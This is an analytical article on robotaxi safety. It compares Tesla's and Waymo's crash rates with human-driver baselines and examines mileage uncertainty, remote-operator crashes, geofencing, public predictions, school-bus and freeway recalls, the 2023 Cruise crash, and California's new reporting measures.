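In February 2026 many news reports repeated the claim that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes the crashes Tesla had reported to NHTSA over roughly eight months. Nobody outside the company knew exactly how far the cars had driven. Tesla had put the total at about 700,000 paid miles through November, and journalists extrapolated that to 800,000 by mid-January. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is about one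 every 57,000 miles.

*By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compared Tesla's 57,000 miles per collision with human figures of 229,000 miles per minor collision, from Tesla's safety report, and 500,000 miles per police-reported crash. Dividing these by 57,000 gives four times and almost nine times the human rate. Some versions of the claim say 3.5 times, which is the result if the 3.5 crashes expected of human drivers are rounded up to four. In January, when nine crashes were on record, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the figure at three times.

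The table adds the two other human rates calculated earlier.

| Human baseline | Miles per event | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 300,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 times |
| Tesla's "minor collisions" | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 times |
| Vehicles in all crashes, including unreported ones | 140,000 | 5.7 | 2.4 times |

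The 500,000-mile figure is the wrong one because it counts crashes instead of the vehicles in them. The 229,000-mile figure is Tesla's estimate of how far an average American vehicle travels between events that nearly set off its air bags, not a measured human crash rate.

The mileage may also be too low. If Tesla's "paid miles" covered only trips with passengers, the total would leave out miles driven empty, although the crash count includes crashes during those miles. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, the fleet would have driven 1.2 million miles, and the "four times" would fall to 2.7 times.

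A more serious problem is that the Standing General Order covers far smaller crashes than any of the baselines except perhaps the last. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one of Tesla's filings, describes a robotaxi that touched the corner of a curb with its rear tire at 2 miles per hour while backing into a parking space. In another filing copied by Platform Aeronaut, the car backed into an electrical pole at 1 mile per hour.

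People who do either of these things rarely call the police. In a third case, also from Platform Aeronaut, an SUV crept forward at a red light and bumped the robotaxi from behind. In all three crashes, the robotaxi was carrying a safety monitor and no passengers.

### How many of the crashes would a person have reported?

As an illustration, if the 22% share of crashes that IIHS counted as reportable also applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be reportable. Human drivers in Austin would be expected to have 2.8 over the same distance, at IIHS's rate of 3.48 per million miles. With only three crashes, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles. That range includes the human rate, so the February data could not show whether Tesla's robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers.

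The 22% share may be too low for Tesla. Its service started a few days after NHTSA's $1,000 damage threshold took effect, so Tesla's filings leave out some trivial crashes of the kind that IIHS counted. A larger share of the crashes in those filings should therefore be worth reporting to the police.

### The record without safety monitors

By November 2026, Tesla was running cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes through September, over "nearly 2 million miles", and another 19 crashes with a monitor on board since July 2025.

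The total of 43 is consistent with Loynds (2026), who counts more than 40 robotaxi incidents in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Eight of them involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, but a person was supervising in four of those.

The mileage is harder to confirm. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced on September 3 that its cars had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. At that pace, the fleet would have reached about 1.4 million by the end of September. Getting close to 2 million would have required roughly doubling its weekly mileage. The crash rate is therefore 12 per million miles using Motorhead's figure, or about 17 using 1.4 million.

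These rates include every reported crash, so the best comparison is with another robotaxi company's full record. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS data. Tesla's rate is at least 1.6 times as high, even though the reporting rule has since narrowed. If Tesla drove 2 million miles, the difference is barely statistically significant. Waymo had also been running driverless cars for years by then, while Tesla was just starting in several new cities.

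Comparing Tesla with human drivers again means assuming, for illustration, that 22% of the 24 crashes were reportable, which would be about five. The true rate could then be between 0.8 and 5.8 reportable crashes per million miles if the cars drove 2 million miles, or between 1.2 and 8.3 if they drove 1.4 million. Both ranges include the human rate for Austin.

We can also avoid relying on the 22% by working backward from the human rate. Human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes in 2 million miles, so the rates would match if seven of the 24 Tesla crashes were reportable. With about 14 or more, we could conclude that Tesla was worse, and with one or none, that it was better. Researchers could settle much of this by reading the account of each crash, as the IIHS team did for Waymo.

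There is no sign that Tesla's driverless crash rate rose in August and September, though with so few crashes we can't be sure that it fell. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are becoming less safe because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but Tesla's mileage grew at least as fast. If the cars had driven about 500,000 miles by the end of July, they had crashed 18 times per million miles. In August and September they crashed about 10 times per million miles on Motorhead's own mileage figure, or 17 on the lower one.

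Injuries would be a better basis for comparison, because they require less guessing about what people report. Motorhead describes one driverless injury crash before October, which led to a hospital visit. Loynds reports that a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour also led to a hospital visit, but doesn't make clear whether the car was driverless. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would be in about 6.5 injury crashes over 2 million miles, or 4.6 over 1.4 million.

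If Tesla's driverless cars have had only one or two injury crashes, they may injure people less often than human drivers do, but the evidence is strong only under the most favorable assumptions. If they had two in 1.4 million miles, a fleet with the human rate of injury crashes would do as well or better about 17% of the time. Tesla's cars may also drive in easier parts of the city than those covered by Waymo's benchmark.

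Injury labels also need careful interpretation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a filing from Dallas in September 2026. The robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The record lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization. It is a real complaint about the ride, but a human driver who hit the same pothole would probably not appear in police crash data.

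### Crashes with a remote driver

In some of the crashes, a Tesla employee in another place was driving. Motorhead found five such cases, three of them after Tesla began removing safety monitors on January 22, 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three of the five:

- In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward. A remote operator took over, drove it up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
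- In January 2026 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.
- In May 2026 a car stopped on a dead-end road in Houston. The remote operator steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that the first two happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

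These crashes were minor, but they complicate the count. A person was driving, so the software did not cause the impact. However, Tesla told NHTSA that the automated system was engaged in all five crashes, and in two of them Tesla did not record a remote operator as the driver. In four of the five, the software had got stuck first, and the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A measure of how well the software steers should exclude these crashes, but an assessment of the whole service should include them.

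Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only when there has been a crash. Interventions that ended safely would not appear in them. To judge how often remote driving leads to a crash, we would need to know how often remote operators drive, and Tesla doesn't publish that.

Waymo, by contrast, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had used only remote assistance, not remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stuck car at 2 miles per hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

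### What outsiders still can't check

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of each crash report: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the account of what happened. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the account of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox and others published theirs. Tesla then released all 17 accounts it had filed.

The release helped Tesla in one respect, because most of the crashes were rear-end collisions and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers, according to Electrek, which had often criticized the company's secrecy. The release also revealed the first two crashes under remote driving, which nobody could have identified from the other fields.

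Even a published account of a crash needs checking against the rest of the report. Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV backed into it in an Austin parking lot in June 2026, but another field in the same report listed the Tesla as backing up.

Much less is public about driver assistance. A Tesla crossed a median on Route 55 and killed a man, and the company's data showed that driver assistance was on. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla redacted the details. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the same problem in three other deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Without the software version, readers can't tell whether a crash involved FSD or Autopilot, so they can't calculate a rate for FSD alone or see whether a new version was less safe.

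In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports accepts that companies may need to protect some technical secrets, but argues that the current rules let them hide details critical to understanding a crash. Researchers can't apply the IIHS method to a crash without knowing what happened.

Tesla's mileage is just as hard to check. On December 2, 2026, the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this included miles with a safety monitor. It probably does, because the driverless fleet had 2 million miles at the end of September and would have needed to drive another 8 million in nine weeks. Dividing the 24 driverless crashes by the new total would therefore give a rate several times too low.

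## Does a car that drives itself only in some places count as a success?

Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of certain cities that the company has chosen. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) will attempt nearly any American road, but the owner has to watch it the whole time. People who argue about which company is ahead often define success differently. Some want the human out of the car, even if it then covers only a small area, while others want a car that works everywhere, even if a person still has to supervise it.

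### Nobody at the wheel, in a limited area

One argument for Waymo's approach is that a car that needs a supervisor can't do some of what people want the technology for. It can't carry a blind person alone or let its owner sleep, and a taxi company using one would still have to pay a driver. Saving that cost was one of the main reasons for building self-driving cars, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

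Waymo expands in steps. In September 2026 it began opening driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Six weeks later, the company announced in *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a ride.

Waymo also argues that its cars face hard driving within their boundaries. It says that at millions of miles a week, they regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, and that they could not have so few crashes if they handled these situations badly.

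Critics reply that the service is tiny. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars would cover about 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 16,000 of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that all American vehicles cover.

The approach is also expensive, because each new city needs cars, depots and staff. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division has other businesses too, so we can't tell how much of the loss is Waymo's.

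### Any road, with a person watching

Tesla is trying to build one system for all roads and improve it until nobody has to watch it. Tesla owners drive about 20 million miles a day with FSD, more than Waymo's fleet covers in a month. Someone in a small town can use FSD today but may wait decades for a robotaxi. If the software became good enough, Tesla could make cars that people already own driverless without launching a service in each city. Brooks says the "carrot" that led many owners to pay for the software in advance was the prospect of running their cars as robotaxis.

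The main objection to this definition of success is that a supervised system can be available on every road without driving well on any of them, because the driver makes up for its mistakes. A car that needed help every ten miles would meet the definition as easily as one that needed help every 10,000. A map of where FSD is available therefore has to come with a measure of how often drivers step in. The best public figure is the volunteers' average of about 1,950 miles between critical disengagements.

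Like Waymo, Tesla runs its robotaxis inside geofences. In October 2026 Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described the added area as about the size of Tesla's entire Houston zone.

### How the limits affect the score

A car with an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, can avoid difficult driving, while the human crash rate includes driving in all conditions. Suppose the drivers in a city have three crashes per million miles on clear roads and nine in snow, and do 5% of their driving in snow. Their average is 3.3. A robotaxi fleet that has three crashes per million miles and parks whenever it snows would look 9% safer than the human drivers, although it is no safer than they are on clear roads.

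The people who would have taken those taxis may still need to travel. If they drive themselves or call an Uber, humans will still drive the city's most dangerous miles, and the fleet's good record doesn't make those miles safer.

This problem barely affects Waymo's published comparison, because neither its cars nor the human drivers in its five areas faced appreciable snow. But in Denver, the human benchmark would include crashes on snowy days, so Waymo's cars would look better than they should if the company suspended service on those days and didn't adjust for it.

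A car can also avoid difficult places within its service area. Waymo adjusts its benchmark by map cells of about half a square mile, which are too large to separate neighbouring junctions. If its cars took longer routes to avoid the worst junction in a cell, the benchmark would still include human drivers' crashes there. Passengers would be safer, but the gain would come from the choice of route rather than from skill at difficult junctions.

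A self-driving car may also not stop exactly where the rider wants. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and complained that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house, which is on a very steep street. Waymo would still count these trips and their miles as successes in its totals.

Restricting where a car drives doesn't always lower its crash rate. Freeway miles are among the safest, so a fleet that stays off freeways has a higher overall crash rate than it would otherwise.

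### How far does Waymo's service reach?

Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passes on estimates that Bloomberg compiled at the beginning of September 2026:

| Area | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
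| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

The total is at least 3,800 cars and about 1,600 square miles, or roughly 1,850 square miles after the October expansion. The table has 14 areas, or 15 cities if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Waymo publishes crash comparisons only for the first five areas, which contain about four-fifths of the cars and two-thirds of the territory.

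The size of a service area in square miles can be misleading. In August 2026 California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area. Waymo's next filing covered 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calls the larger coverage a statement of intent, since the filing doesn't show where any rides took place.

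Ride counts are better evidence that people can use the service. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50% more than a year earlier. Herger suggests about 4 million rides a month nationwide. That is probably too high, because it is based on 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone, and the state's figures make it more likely that 1.4 million is the total for all of California, including Los Angeles. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as its California cars, the national total would be a little under 3 million.

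Waymo also reports the share of ride requests it meets. In California this was between 95.0% and 95.9% in every quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*. People requested 3.9 million trips in the last quarter, so about 175,000 went unmet. The share is a good measure of whether Waymo has enough cars but not of how widely it operates, because people are unlikely to request trips they know it doesn't cover.

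Waymo's cars run day and night, but the company stopped freeway driving on May 19, 2026, after several safety incidents, and began to bring it back at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, before rising 24% in September. The timing fits the freeway pause, though other causes may have contributed. The range of roads a company's cars use can therefore shrink as well as grow, and a map of its service area would not show this kind of change.

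### Does a safety record carry over to the next city?

Waymo's city figures give some reason to count such a car as a success. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Chance alone could explain the gap, since we would see differences at least this large about 19% of the time if the true rate were the same in all five areas.

Austin and Atlanta are the most useful tests, because Waymo opened its service to the public there in 2025, after building its record elsewhere. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between 0.3 and 0.9 in Austin and between 0.3 and 1.7 in Atlanta. Both ranges are far below the human rates of 3.25 in Austin and 6.44 in Atlanta. But both cities are warm and get little snow, so these results aren't evidence of how the cars would do in a Boston winter.

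Waymo expects similar results in new areas because it puts each version of its software through the same safety process before release. That is a good reason for optimism, but confirming it in a new city takes time. A Waymo car drives roughly 4,500 miles a month. If a new city had 50 cars and human drivers there crashed as often as in Waymo's five areas, it would take about eight months to show an 80% reduction in injury crashes and, unless the fleet grew, about 11 years to show the same reduction in serious injuries.

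Insurers can't wait that long, because they have to set a price before the cars arrive. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang starts from a standard insurance method that blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities. The weight on the city's own record is:

miles driven in the city ÷ (miles driven in the city + K)

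K is the number of miles Waymo would have to drive in a city for that city's own record to count for half of the estimate. Jang's weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. If the cities really do differ a lot, K is small and each city's own record soon counts for most of the estimate. K is large when most of the variation between cities is due to chance, and the estimate then stays close to the average.

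The table shows the result for 648 Waymo crashes reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026. Most were minor, so these rates are much higher than the injury rates above.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
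| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |
| All four | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

The blending changes Austin's rate the most, lowering it from 10.15 to 6.12. The adjustment was justified, because the mileage for Austin looks much too low. Jang had no monthly mileage by city, so he divided the total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven through 2025. But Austin was new and growing fast, and Waymo's figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026. Even if half of Austin's mileage through 2025 came before June 2025, the city's rate would be about 6, close to the average.

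A city with no miles would get the average under this formula, whether it resembled Phoenix or Boston. Jang therefore adds a measure of similarity. He divides seven cities into small hexagons and describes each hexagon by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network learns to place hexagons close together when human drivers crash at similar rates there. By this measure Boston is most like San Francisco, with a similarity of 0.87 out of 1, and Denver is most like Austin (0.76) and Phoenix (0.74). The forecast for a new city gives more weight to the cities it resembles.

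| City | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% range | After 1 million miles with no crashes | After 1 million miles with 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 1.76 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 2.13 |

Earlier evidence gets less weight in cities where the forecast is more uncertain. Miami has the widest forecast range, so its first million miles change the estimate the most.

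The forecasts of about one crash per million miles are implausibly low, because the four cities that supply the evidence have between 2.9 and 10. This is probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version, which the model estimates separately. Adding the effect of the version that nearly all the cars run would multiply the forecasts by about six, to between four and seven crashes per million miles, which is within the range of the existing cities.

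The similarity measure is also unproven. When Jang left out one city at a time and tried to predict its crashes, treating all cities as identical did very badly, but the learned similarities did no better than simpler methods. His simulations suggest it would take about 12 cities to show an advantage reliably. Waymo now has more than that, although most have few miles so far. The network also learns only from human drivers' crashes, so it could miss places that are hard mainly for automated cars, such as construction zones.

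### Forecasts and bets

Several public predictions about self-driving cars would be right under one definition of success and wrong under another.

#### Elon Musk's promises

In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Victor Luckerson, in a Ringer article that Brooks quotes, took this to mean Level 5. At the end of 2026, Tesla still requires owners to pay attention.

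Musk's later promises were about a taxi service. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he lowered the target to doubling a fleet of about 30. He also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. Brooks found on January 1, 2026 that the service was not running in any of them.

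By July 2026 Tesla was reporting unsupervised miles in six cities. Someone who counts a geofenced service as success could say that Musk was right but late, while someone who holds him to his 2019 promise would say that Tesla still hasn't kept it.

Whether Tesla had launched its service in Austin depended on the definition of a launch. Tesla began carrying passengers there in June 2025, but only people it had invited. The odds of a launch on the betting site Polymarket fell sharply, because the bet's terms required the service to be open to all Austin residents. A week later, Fortune (2025) put the odds of that happening in July at less than one in three.

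#### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most of them give a year before which something will not happen:

| Prediction about US driverless taxis | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Waymo offers more than this |
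| Service in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive themselves at other times | 2025 | Waymo has the cities, but not the dual use |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo has about 15 |
| Pickup and drop-off anywhere, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Disputed |
| Service on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

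Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one in his 2032 prediction, eight years early. But he doesn't accept that it is driverless, because people in a control center can advise the cars.

Under SAE International's definitions, a car that gets remote assistance can still be Level 4, so by that standard Brooks was much too pessimistic. He also seems to have overestimated how often the cars need help, writing in January that it was believed to be every few miles. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles, though this may leave out requests the team answered without the car stopping. Brooks is more convincing about "anywhere", since Waymo still chooses where to stop.

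Brooks has since relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he allows services with remote helpers and declares the prediction correct 18 months early, because he doesn't see how Waymo could go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. Waymo has already passed ten, but it would still have to more than triple its total in a year. A looser count that included Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale would narrow the gap a little, because Waymo's Phoenix service covers parts of all three and each is among the 100 biggest US cities.

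The same article rules out Tesla on the ground that its robotaxis always have a human driver inside or in a car following behind. By then Tesla was reporting hundreds of thousands of unsupervised miles, so that claim was at least partly out of date. Brooks also predicts that, until the start of 2036, Waymo and Zoox will be the only American companies that matter, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether they make money.

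#### The Carmack and Atwood bet

In 2022 John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a "major city" as any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must do all the driving "under all conditions", except in natural disasters or emergencies, and the passenger need only choose a destination.

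Waymo carries passengers with no driver in six of the ten biggest US cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Carmack would have won his bet if it had been about driverless taxis, but it requires a Level 5 car, which nobody has built. Waymo's cars are Level 4 because they work only where and when the company allows.

The bet's written terms may be even harder to meet than Level 5, which doesn't require a car to drive in a white-out snowstorm that would stop a person. Atwood is ahead with just over three years left, and Waymo's expansion to more cities won't change that.

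## What do crash rates leave out?

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. They also count each crash only once, however badly the car or its owner behaves afterward. Many of the events that have led regulators to act against self-driving car companies since 2023 involved one of these two kinds of behavior.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, after video showed a Waymo going around a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases. Schools in Austin documented 19, including one in which a student was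 crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the cause in a filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive off to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, although they already had the new software.

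Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, so the episode did not raise its crash rate. The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the behavior was safe, because even if none of the 25 cases in Austin and Atlanta ended in a collision, the chance of hitting someone could have been as high as 11% each time, at 95% confidence. The real risk was probably far lower, since Waymo says the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the bus.

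Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered, but no public source has that number for Waymo.

The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. That could be consistent with NHTSA's finding, since the later incidents may have happened over the winter or gone without a citation. NHTSA has not made public how many incidents it identified.

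Waymo could also have reduced its violations without changing its software, by encountering fewer school buses. In an email on November 24, 2025, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pickup and drop-off times, as a letter about the Austin cases had requested.

Crash statistics do include a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. NHTSA lists it as one crash with one injury. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. That crash adds more to an injury-crash rate than all the school-bus violations combined.

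### Construction zones and flooded roads

Waymo paused freeway driving in the spring of 2026 after a similar failure. NHTSA said the cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo decided on a recall on June 8 and began updating the software on June 16. According to its NHTSA filing, it began returning to freeways on June 25, about a month before the late July restart mentioned earlier, so the June 25 date may refer to driving without passengers.

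On November 17 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said the incidents happened on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

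Waymo then paused all freeway driving in the US. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

California's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely enough to cause a severe injury that the state can't wait for an investigation to finish. The DMV could act before anyone was hurt. A crash rate would have been little help anyway, because Waymo doesn't yet publish one for freeways.

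Waymo also recalled its fleet in April 2026 because its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The first incident involved an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. As an interim fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, NHTSA reports. These changes made the service safer by keeping cars away from water, but they didn't make the cars better at recognizing a flooded road.

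### Stalled cars and emergency crews

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo suspended its service. A few days later, the company explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests came in at once that the responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

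Crash rates don't count a stopped car that blocks an ambulance unless there is a collision. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year. The department also reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied this and said the ambulance had room to pass. Crash reports and mileage couldn't settle the dispute because there was no crash.

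Three days after the disputed ambulance case, a fire engine on an emergency call hit a Cruise car at an intersection and injured its passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The crash counted once in the statistics, but it got a strong response, partly because the fire department had been complaining for months.

Under California's 2026 rules, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and when officials close off an area, the companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

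### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

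Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

Cruise met officials from the DMV the next day. The DMV said the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging later, from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had intended to play the full video without describing what it showed. Internet problems interrupted the video, and nobody told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it.

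On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, citing the safety risk and the missing information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one.

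A table of crash rates would count all of this as one vehicle in one serious-injury crash, which another driver started. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. By Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over that distance. If this was Cruise's only such crash, its record on serious crashes looked better than that of human drivers.

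Chen and Shladover later found that Cruise's overall crash rate was about four times Waymo's, so it was a warning of sorts. But most of those crashes were minor, and nobody could have predicted from them that the software would fail to recognize a person under the car.

Cruise supplied the best evidence of how rare the fault was. When it recalled 950 cars that November to change what they do after a crash, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash in its first 5 million miles. The fault would have added at most 0.1 crashes per million miles to a total rate of about 60, far too little to notice.

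A crash rate also can't show whether a company will be honest with regulators after a crash, and Cruise lost its permits partly because it wasn't. Crash rates depend on that honesty, because the companies write the federal reports that researchers count.

### What California counts now

California dropped its disengagement reports in 2026 because the DMV thought they revealed little about safety. Some of the new measures cover the kinds of failure described above. The table combines the final definitions in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* with the braking threshold and scope from its February 2026 press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

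| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing with a safety driver, and commercial service |
| Immobilized vehicle | A driverless car stops in an active lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
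| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 m/s, with braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles | Distance driven | Testing and commercial service |
| Police notice | An officer reports that a car driving itself broke a traffic law | Testing and commercial service |

#### System failures

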